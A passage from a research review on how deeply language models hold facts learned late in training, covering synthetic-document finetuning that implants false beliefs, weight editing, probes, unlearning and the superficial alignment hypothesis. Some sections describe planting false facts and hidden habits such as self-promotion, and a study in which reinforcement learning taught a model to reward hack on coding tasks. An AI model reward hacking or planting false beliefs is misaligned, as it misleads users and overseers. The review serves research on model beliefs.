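3. The language model criticises and revises each document. Clearer statements of the fact and better consistency with the description help most, while realism matters much less.
4. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of each of 40,000 synthetic documents and mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Training does not score the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
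5. They train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mix with LoRA, using ordinary next-token prediction.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, which starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. Each of the resulting 33,000 ideas becomes between one and ten documents.

The documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments average about 500 tokens, and the model trains on some 20 million tokens about a single subject. By comparison, Chang and colleagues showed OLMo each of their invented passages at most ten times.

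Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others. One was prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the one that worked best.

The other method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It treats a matrix W in one feed-forward block as a lookup table. The activations for a subject, k, go in, and a vector that leads to the answer comes out. To replace 350°F with 450°F, AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ such that

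(W + Δ)k = v′ and Δk₀ = 0

Here v′ is a vector that leads to the new answer, and k₀ stands for activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition keeps the matrix's output the same on that text, which should protect the model's other knowledge.

### How the three methods compared

AlphaEdit did badly on almost everything. It often changed one aspect of a fact without changing what followed from it, and making many more edits per claim didn't help. The test was somewhat unfair to weight editing, which suits simple swaps like changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences. Short sentences lost their connection to one another, while long ones blurred the representation of the subject that the edit relies on.

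Prompting and synthetic documents both led models to use the false facts in indirectly related tasks. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

Prompting and training on synthetic documents produced different results when the models were challenged. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the prompted model answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents repeated the invented result and added supporting details. It also defended the result throughout the debate, whereas the prompted model eventually admitted that its account had problems.

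Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. This may reflect how models reason more than how deeply they hold the belief. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't encourage models to question what they already believe.

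Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the false facts fell substantially. Search results supporting the false version swayed the original model about as much, so this susceptibility isn't specific to knowledge learned late.

### The role of plausibility

The 24 false facts fall into four classes, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows:

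| Class | Facts | What they contradict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | nothing in the training data | The United States never implemented the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | reports of recent events | Kansas voters approved the abortion amendment |
| Subtle | 5 | technical knowledge, on inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
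| Egregious | 9 | basic science, history or everyday knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Synthetic documents worked well for the first three classes of facts but unreliably for egregious ones. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a passage stating the law, the model could identify it as false. Belief in egregious facts was also weak when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds, shown side by side.

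The model's probabilities before training predicted fairly well which facts it would later believe. Across the 24 facts, the log probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted the later belief rate with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well.

Less plausible facts also need more material. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but egregious facts kept benefiting from more. Replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones made little difference to belief in the more plausible facts, but it cut belief in an egregious claim about a supposedly common type of code comment from 80% to 50%.

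The classes are rough, since the cake temperature and the inverse cube law both count as egregious, though the cake temperature contradicts far less of what the model has learned. Scores for events after the cutoff are also hard to interpret, because the original model often favoured the false version already. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false versions, in which those events never happened, seemed more likely.

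The probes showed a similar gradient. The standard probe was trained to tell true from false using 200 simple statements about which category something belongs to. In models trained on synthetic documents, it mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false, except when the implanted facts were the most egregiously false. But prompting had much the same effect on this probe, even though prompted beliefs collapsed under pressure.

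The researchers therefore tried a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B. They taught the model 20 false facts and 20 true ones through synthetic documents, and added 20 subjects they had not taught. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Since some of the synthetic documents were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic material. The probe still detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

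The model may still believe a fact that the probe flags as false, because the probe relied partly on features associated with surprise, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may also miss a false fact that the model doesn't believe. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training makes true and false statements harder to separate in general.

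### What this means for late knowledge

These facts came after all of the model's other training, and the plausible ones passed nearly every test, so late timing doesn't prevent a model from integrating a fact. Keeping the change to the weights small doesn't prevent it either, since LoRA corrections of rank 1, the smallest possible, also produced strong belief after ten passes through the documents.

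But the experiments don't show that late facts are learned as deeply as early ones given the same exposure. Few facts in pretraining get 20 million tokens of clear, consistent support, and the variety of the documents made models much better at using a fact indirectly.

The failures probably occur because the taught facts conflict with the model's other knowledge, which could happen whenever the facts were taught. A model trained on a few thousand documents about inverse cube gravity at the start of pretraining, and on millions about the inverse square law afterwards, would presumably not believe the inverse cube law either. An experiment to separate the effect of timing from that of conflict would have to teach one model a false fact early and another the same fact late, with the same amount of contrary evidence for both.

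### Role-play and the judge

A model might pass these tests by pretending to believe the fact. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that each false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it abandoned subtle false facts and false past events much more often than the model trained on documents did.

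They also trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend the facts were true. When they removed that prompt, the model stopped acting as if they were. But labelling the synthetic documents as false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Training on documents therefore seems to do something different from teaching the model to play a role.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for hidden disbelief in the activations of Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make more likely in the output. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while the model processed text that treated a false fact as true. These words came up often in the original model, but in a model trained on synthetic documents,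 they came up often only for false facts it had not learned. This is good evidence against role-play, although the lens could miss disbelief that takes some other form.

Behavioural tests of belief call for caution because models can apparently learn a general skill of acting as if a fact were true without mentioning where it came from. In the same study, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about 10,000 false facts, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact. On simple questions about new facts stated only in the prompt, this model's belief rate was 0.86, compared with 0.09 for the original model.

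The scores in *Believe It or Not* also depend on a judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which classifies answers by whether they fit the true or the false world. The researchers leave out answers that it labels ambiguous, and its instructions differ between tests. Suppose 100 answers about bakeries include 30 that assume the false temperature, 450°F, 10 that assume the true one, 350°F, and 60 that mention no temperature. In the Fermi test, the 60 count as ambiguous, so the belief rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. In the test of causal implications, an answer that leaves out the false fact normally counts as fitting the true world, so the same answers would give 30%. Comparing methods within one test is therefore much safer than comparing scores between tests.

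Training on false documents may also make a model more likely to believe other false things. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained a finished Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI model with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. Afterwards, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, an effect they call reality drift. Adding a tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used roughly halved the model's belief in fictional and made-up things, but also weakened the trained habit.

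### Survival under later training

Slocum and colleagues tested their models straight after teaching them, so they didn't measure whether the facts survived further training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) measured this for direct edits to a model's weights. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on common-sense questions. The share of successful edits fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. On GPT-J, an older model, it fell only from 99.3% to 84.7%.

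Fine-tuning may undo edits by changing weights other than the edited ones. Cheng and colleagues found that edits decayed more when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers than when they fine-tuned every layer. This is probably because the activations reaching the edited layer had changed, so they no longer matched the altered entry in the lookup table. These figures alone don't show whether pretrained facts would have decayed less.

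Knowledge from synthetic documents can last longer. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on ordinary web text mixed with documents about an AI model that promotes animal welfare. They then fine-tuned it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. The resulting model still gave the invented things in the documents a 94 to 95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a control model not trained on the documents. For made-up things that were not in the documents, the figure was only 5 points above the control, so a greater general tendency to believe made-up things can't explain the lasting belief.

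The behaviour described in the documents was weaker after fine-tuning. The model scored 46 out of 100 for promoting animal welfare, compared with 66 for a model that got the documents last and 29 for the control. Commercial models go through far more fine-tuning than this. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether values taught through documents persist, with some effects lasting through reinforcement learning and others disappearing during training to reason.

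A belief can also fail to influence what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave much more widely, but a prompt during training that presents the hacking as acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same message before this training, with about 56,000 synthetic documents. Llama 3.3 70B then expressed the belief consistently, including under adversarial questioning.

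The model was then trained with reinforcement learning to cheat on coding problems. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Learning to hack still made the model misbehave, even though it approved of reward hacking when asked.

Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model had no strong link between the two. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often, so this late association shaped later learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical fine-tuning can produce different values depending on the documents a model was trained on beforehand.

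Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment, and approval of reward hacking is a more diffuse belief than a baking temperature. Still, the result fits the plausibility findings, in which late facts did worst when they contradicted a lot of earlier knowledge.

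## What late training changes inside the network

The usual argument that late knowledge is shallow assumes that late training changes the weights little. This assumption holds up well for fine-tuning that teaches a model how to answer, because the model learned most of what it needs in pretraining. It is much weaker for new facts, which the model has to store somewhere. Researchers have measured the size of the change by counting training examples, bits, neurons and directions in the weights, and the same change can be small by one count and large by another.

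### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

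"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from forums such as Stack Exchange, and the researchers wrote 200 of them. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading commercial models of April 2023. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

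The experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can bring out a lot of pretrained ability. But Zhou and colleagues didn't try to teach the model new facts, so they couldn't measure how well it would retain them. Their hypothesis is about how much of a finished model's knowledge comes from late training, but a model could learn only 1% of its facts late and still retain those facts as firmly as the rest.

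### More examples, better reasoning

Other researchers soon tested whether a few examples really are enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

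P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The law has to fail as accuracy nears 100%.

The models did learn style quickly. GPT-4o sorted their wrong answers by type of error, and formatting had mostly stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Preference ratings like those in *LIMA* can miss this difference. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model got 14.7% of a mathematics test right and the mathematics model got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA prompt, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24%.

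When fine-tuning raises accuracy, the model may be learning to apply an ability it already had rather than gaining a new one. For a cleaner test, the researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each. They report that a model already fine-tuned on other multi-step questions learned and used these events better than the base model did. The fine-tuned model also started ahead, answering 32% of the direct questions correctly before being taught the events, compared with 8% for the base model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that late training can only change style.

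### Changing only the output layer

One way to separate style from the rest is to let fine-tuning change only the model's choice of words. The last step in a language model multiplies the final layer's activations, h, by an output matrix W, which gives a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, took the base version of Llama 2, froze everything else, and trained a correction to this matrix:

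scores = (W + ΔW)h

They trained the correction to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat, the version Meta fine-tuned for conversation. The correction can change which words the model prefers, but not how the earlier layers process the question.

The correction reproduced all of the chat version's improvement in safety and toxicity. On average, it reproduced 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% of the improvement in school mathematics. In the 7B model, it raised mathematics accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version. In one mathematics problem, the corrected model copied the chat version's step-by-step layout and correctly worked out three costs of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

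So even ordinary chat training made useful changes before the output layer. The percentages are only a rough guide to how large those changes were, because even a tiny change to an earlier layer would count as deep under this definition. A correction to the output matrix can also be large, since Llama 2 7B's output matrix contains about 131 million numbers.

### The hypothesis restated in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the different measures on one scale. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

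C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, for programs that can also use the model weights θ

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large but the second is small when θ comes from a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones and took their length as an upper limit on the shortest length. Each program consisted of Python code and either a prompt, a set of training examples or a LoRA correction. They used the model itself to compress the text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model already predicts well takes very few bits. Standard code libraries didn't count towards the length.

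Some of the programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. No program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K when randomly initialised weights replaced the pretrained ones.

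So both sides of the earlier dispute could be right. A short program can take a model most of the way to its best score, and the last few points can still need much more information. For Olmo 3 7B, the shortest program found for its best GSM8K score was about 5 million bits long. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving until programs reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After the later phases of training, scores were higher and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. Part of this drop in useful program length may be because the later phases included the training examples for these tests.

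Vergara-Browne and colleagues also point out that the size of a weight change can overstate what the model learned by a factor of a hundred. Other researchers had compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and concluded that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, that would be about 3 billion bits. But the largest fine-tuning dataset in the Vergara-Browne experiments takes up only 30 million bits, and that data is enough to reproduce the fine-tuned model from the pretrained one.

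Their experiments cover skills, not isolated facts, for which the same measure gives a very different result. Suppose we want a model to know the birth years of 1,000 invented people, drawn evenly from a century. Each year contains log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, and no pretrained model can predict any of it. A program that gets every year right therefore needs about 6,600 bits, more than it took to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72% in school mathematics. Late training has to add all of this information, as pretraining would if the model learned the birth years then.

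The hypothesis is thus well supported for style, and partly supported for skills the model has nearly learned by the end of pretraining. It fails for facts the model has never seen, such as the birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught to Llama 3 and the false baking temperatures in *Believe It or Not*. A count of bits also doesn't measure how long the information lasts or how easily unlearning removes it.

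### Small changes over intact abilities

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning leaves the underlying model unchanged comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They built tasks simple enough to know exactly which abilities a model had. For the main task, they pretrained a small network to count how often a chosen letter occurs in a string. The chosen letter was nearly always "a" and rarely "b". They then fine-tuned the network to count "b".

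They also planted a shortcut. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so the network could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call an addition of this kind a wrapper, since the old ability is still there underneath. They looked for wrappers in several ways:

- They removed the neurons that most hindered the old task. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count "a", and accuracy at counting "b" fell.
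- They trained linear probes on each layer. In most cases, the probes could still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned network.
- They fine-tuned the network on counting "a" again. When pretraining had included plenty of "b"s, it recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. When "b" had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps. A network pretrained to count only "b" needed 4,500, and got there only at the higher of two learning rates.

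The effect was weaker at that higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining average. At that rate, the probes had more trouble finding the old count when "b" had been rare in pretraining. In a second set of networks, which the researchers built by hand to count "a", fine-tuning at a high rate changed which letters the networks attended to when there was no shortcut, but with the shortcut they still attended to "a".

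They tested the idea on language models trained on short children's stories. The models learned to write stories with plot twists and were then fine-tuned to stop. One version of the fine-tuning cut the share of stories with twists to 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56%, compared with 31% for a model that also started at 12% but had never seen twists. By 3,000 steps, the model that had never seen twists had caught up, at 81% compared with 75% for the other model.

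These results show that early abilities survive late training, but not that late knowledge is shallow. The new task was designed to need little new learning, since the model could solve it by adding one to a count it already knew how to compute, whereas learning a new birthday offers no such shortcut. The low learning rates in these experiments also matter. Olmo 3 7B starts both midtraining and supervised fine-tuning at learning rates within the range used in its pretraining, so we can't assume that its late training produces only wrappers.

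Unlearning comes closer to the wrapper picture, because it usually trains the model to stop giving an answer it has already learned. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used gradient difference and a form of preference tuning to suppress ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, in each of two models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They then restored one part of the network at a time to its original state and measured how much closer the outputs came to those of the original model, on a scale where 1 means complete recovery.

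Restoring the stored vectors in the feed-forward blocks (the memory vectors from the work on knowledge entropy) had almost no effect, with recovery below 0.001. Restoring the vectors' coefficients in the last two or three layers raised recovery to 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised it above 0.9. Unlearning had apparently changed how the model retrieves the facts and left the stored vectors almost unchanged.

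The high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the restored coefficients come from running the original model on the same question. Putting them back into the last layers therefore supplies much of the original answer. The near-zero score for the stored vectors is better evidence, because it shows that the damage was elsewhere. This result fits how easily pretrained facts were recovered in Deeb and Roger's experiments, but Hong and colleagues didn't test facts learned in fine-tuning, so we don't know whether unlearning affects those facts differently.

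### Circuits for new facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, found that learning new facts late in training changes earlier layers of the network as well as the last ones. If late facts were stored as a thin layer on top, learning them would mainly change the last layers. They continued the pretraining of four small models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, on biographies of invented people. At each checkpoint they looked for the knowledge circuit, a small part of the network that can recall the facts on its own. They scored every connection between components by its effect on the answer and kept the strongest 8,000 to 50,000, enough to reproduce over 70% of the model's performance.

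The circuits developed in two stages. In the first, attention heads that copy an answer towards the output appeared in the middle and later layers, and the set of important connections changed quickly. This stage lasted about seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small and one in the larger TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. In the second, the layout was fairly stable, and recall improved mainly because the earlier layers built richer representations of each person. In GPT-2 Small, circuits with a layout from after the transition ended up performing 54% better than those with an earlier layout. The researchers call this order "deep-to-shallow", referring only to the position of the layers.

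Ou and colleagues note that this matches the mechanism earlier work found for recalling facts in general, in which early layers gather information about a subject and later attention heads extract the part needed to answer the question. New facts seem to use the same machinery as old ones, but the researchers didn't trace pretrained facts in the same models, so they could have missed differences of degree. They also found that models learned new facts about a person more easily when they already had some information about that person, which has more to do with how a fact connects to existing knowledge than with when it is learned.

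### New directions in the weights

How a developer fine-tunes a model also affects where the changes end up. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input, v, and produces one direction in the output, u, with strength σ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after fine-tuning. With LoRA, the ten strongest directions in a matrix often included some that were unlike any direction in the pretrained matrix, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, produced almost none and made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA corrections of very high rank behaved like full fine-tuning.

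The intruders harmed old abilities more than they helped new ones. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics with LoRA, the researchers reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Mathematics accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's predictions on pretraining text fell by a third. When they instead weakened pretrained directions of similar strength, the damage grew.

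LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning in a single round of training. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on six tasks in succession, the model lost the earlier tasks faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Each round of LoRA added its own intruders. The experiment tested tasks, not facts, but much of the evidence on late knowledge also comes from models trained with LoRA. Kawakami and colleagues, Borisiuk and colleagues, and Chew and colleagues all used it to teach models the facts that the researchers later suppressed. Some of the apparent properties of late knowledge in those studies could therefore be effects of LoRA.

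### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a single subject can also change how a model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the samples.

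That average difference reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated it into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant, depending on the model. When they amplified it while a model answered ordinary prompts, the answers drifted towards the training material. One model that had learned false baking facts started explaining how to bake a cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without these results identified it for only 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions.

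This change is large and widespread, but it is not the fact itself. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along this one direction with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

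The trace comes from narrow data and has little to do with timing. Ordinary chat training happens just as late but left little or no trace. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers in *Believe It or Not*, and their models came to believe most of the false facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the mixing also weakened belief in the false facts.

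### Locating a fact and changing it

It is tempting to infer from all this that a fact is easy to change if researchers can find it in a few places. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a closely related assumption, that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They located 652 pretrained facts in GPT-J by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

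1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add noise to the words "Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Put the original activations back in a few layers at a time. The layers that restore the most probability are the ones that carry the fact.

They then used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix directly, to replace each fact with a false one. Edits generally worked no better in the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all facts and layers, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%.

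ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried four variants of the editing problem. Tracing helped in one, which closely imitated the tracing procedure, but even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

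A likely reason is that an edit elsewhere in the network can override a fact without removing it. So a fact's location is poor evidence of its depth. Finding a fact learned late in the last few layers wouldn't show that it is easier to change than a fact learned early and found in the middle layers. Where unlearning changes the network may be more useful evidence, since Chen, Hsieh and colleagues could use it to partly predict whether forgotten facts would return.

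### A trace of training order

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that the order of training leaves a trace inside a network. The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that Llama 3.2 1B couldn't use what it had already learned about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, with five passes through each. They then recorded the model's activations on questions that had not appeared in training, such as what a given string means.

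The researchers averaged each group's activations at the last token in layer 13 of 16, then took the direction from the sixth group's average to the first group's. Along this direction, all six averages lined up in the order of training. The same direction also ordered the groups in separate training runs with different strings and differently worded questions. Activations for people the model had not yet learned about fell beyond the oldest group.

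The individual activations overlapped a good deal, but linear probes could still tell the groups apart. A probe trained on some people from the first and last groups classified other people from those groups with over 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the older ones. The researchers balanced the data for activation size and for the model's confidence, and neither fully explained the result. They also took a model that had learned two groups in succession and fine-tuned it to state which group a string came from. It was right about 80% of the time.

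These results don't show that recent facts are shallower. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the older groups again, that group moved to the recent end. Training a group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further in the same direction. The position therefore depends on how recently and how much the model trained on a fact, and an early fact that kept recurring until the end of pretraining could look as recent as one learned in the last phase. The experiments on survival found that extra training also makes facts last longer, so a fact at the recent end could even be more durable.

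A probe can also detect a difference that has no effect on the model's behavior. These probes detect when the model last saw material about a person, whereas the probes in *Believe It or Not* were meant to detect whether the model treats a statement as true. Neither kind measures how easily further training or unlearning would remove a fact. All six groups came late, in fine-tuning, so the experiment does not compare them with facts from pretraining.

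One result isolates an effect of order. After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all the groups mixed together. By then the model had trained on every group equally often and equally recently, but a probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Most of the decline in accuracy came in the first few passes, after which it stayed fairly level. When the researchers mixed the groups from the start, probes did no better than guessing, so the original order had a weak but lasting effect. To find out whether that effect matters for depth, someone would have to train such a model on unrelated text and check whether it loses facts from the first and last groups at different rates.

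## Repetition, wording and connectedness as rival explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues could isolate an effect of training order because their six groups of facts were otherwise alike. Comparisons between celebrities and invented people lack that control, since celebrities usually appear in training data far more often, in more wordings and alongside more related facts. Chew and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they describe fine-tuned facts as relatively isolated. If repetition, wording or connectedness can make a fact look deep, timing may explain much less of the apparent difference in depth between early and late knowledge.

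### Repetition

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, varied how often a model saw a fact without changing when the model learned it. They trained small models of 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. About 1,670 of them appeared ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models correctly answered about 80% of new questions about both groups, so a simple recall test would have shown no difference between them.

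The researchers then used gradient ascent on questions about where people worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography instead, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on the frequent people. Larger models showed the same pattern. By contrast, training the models to answer "I don't know" left sentence-completion accuracy above 98% for both groups.

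So facts learned at the same time can differ in the way that early and late facts are supposed to. But the experiment doesn't isolate repetition. The researchers drew new sentence templates for each of the ten biographies, so the frequent facts also came in more wordings.

Krishnan and colleagues also tested real facts in OLMo 7B, whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often a subject and its answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other. For capital cities, the median count was about 4,900 in the low-frequency group and 1.7 million in the high-frequency group. For book authors, the medians were 124 and 21,362. When unlearning harmed the model's other abilities to a similar degree, it suppressed the rarer facts more. Even when the model stopped naming the high-frequency capitals, its score on a true-or-false test of them stayed at 99% or higher. Borisiuk and colleagues found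 no consistent effect of popularity, but they ranked facts by Wikipedia links instead of counting them in the training data.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, suggest why repetition might protect a fact. They analyse a model with a single layer and define the salience of a fact as

S = aᵀWs

Here s and a are vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is a weight matrix. S, the fact's salience, is the score that the subject alone gives to the correct answer, and it grows as the model sees the fact in pretraining. The model divides its attention between the subject's name and the words that indicate what kind of answer is needed. It can answer wrongly once the name's share falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. If d is 1, the model can get a fact with a salience of 2 wrong once the name's share falls to 50%,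 while a fact with a salience of 20 holds until the share falls to 5%.

Fine-tuning that draws attention away from names would therefore hide rare facts first, even though W would still contain them all. Ghosal and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on little-known facts has this effect in their simplified model. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on the less familiar half of a question set led to accuracy 4 to 7 points lower than fine-tuning on the more familiar half. In their simulations, the difference shrank with more pretraining, as every fact became familiar.

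A model can forget even facts that are repeated often. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing what a model learns from its pretraining data, compares checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The model forgot roughly 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times between checkpoints, and learned roughly 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. It learned the highest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, so it could evidently still learn new facts late in training.

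### Wording

A model can see a fact hundreds of times in pretraining and still be unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The biographies of the people in the test differed only in wording and sentence order:

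| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One, with every biography in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

When each person had one biography, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy while reading the biography, but it could answer few questions except some about birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times still couldn't answer questions about the other people.

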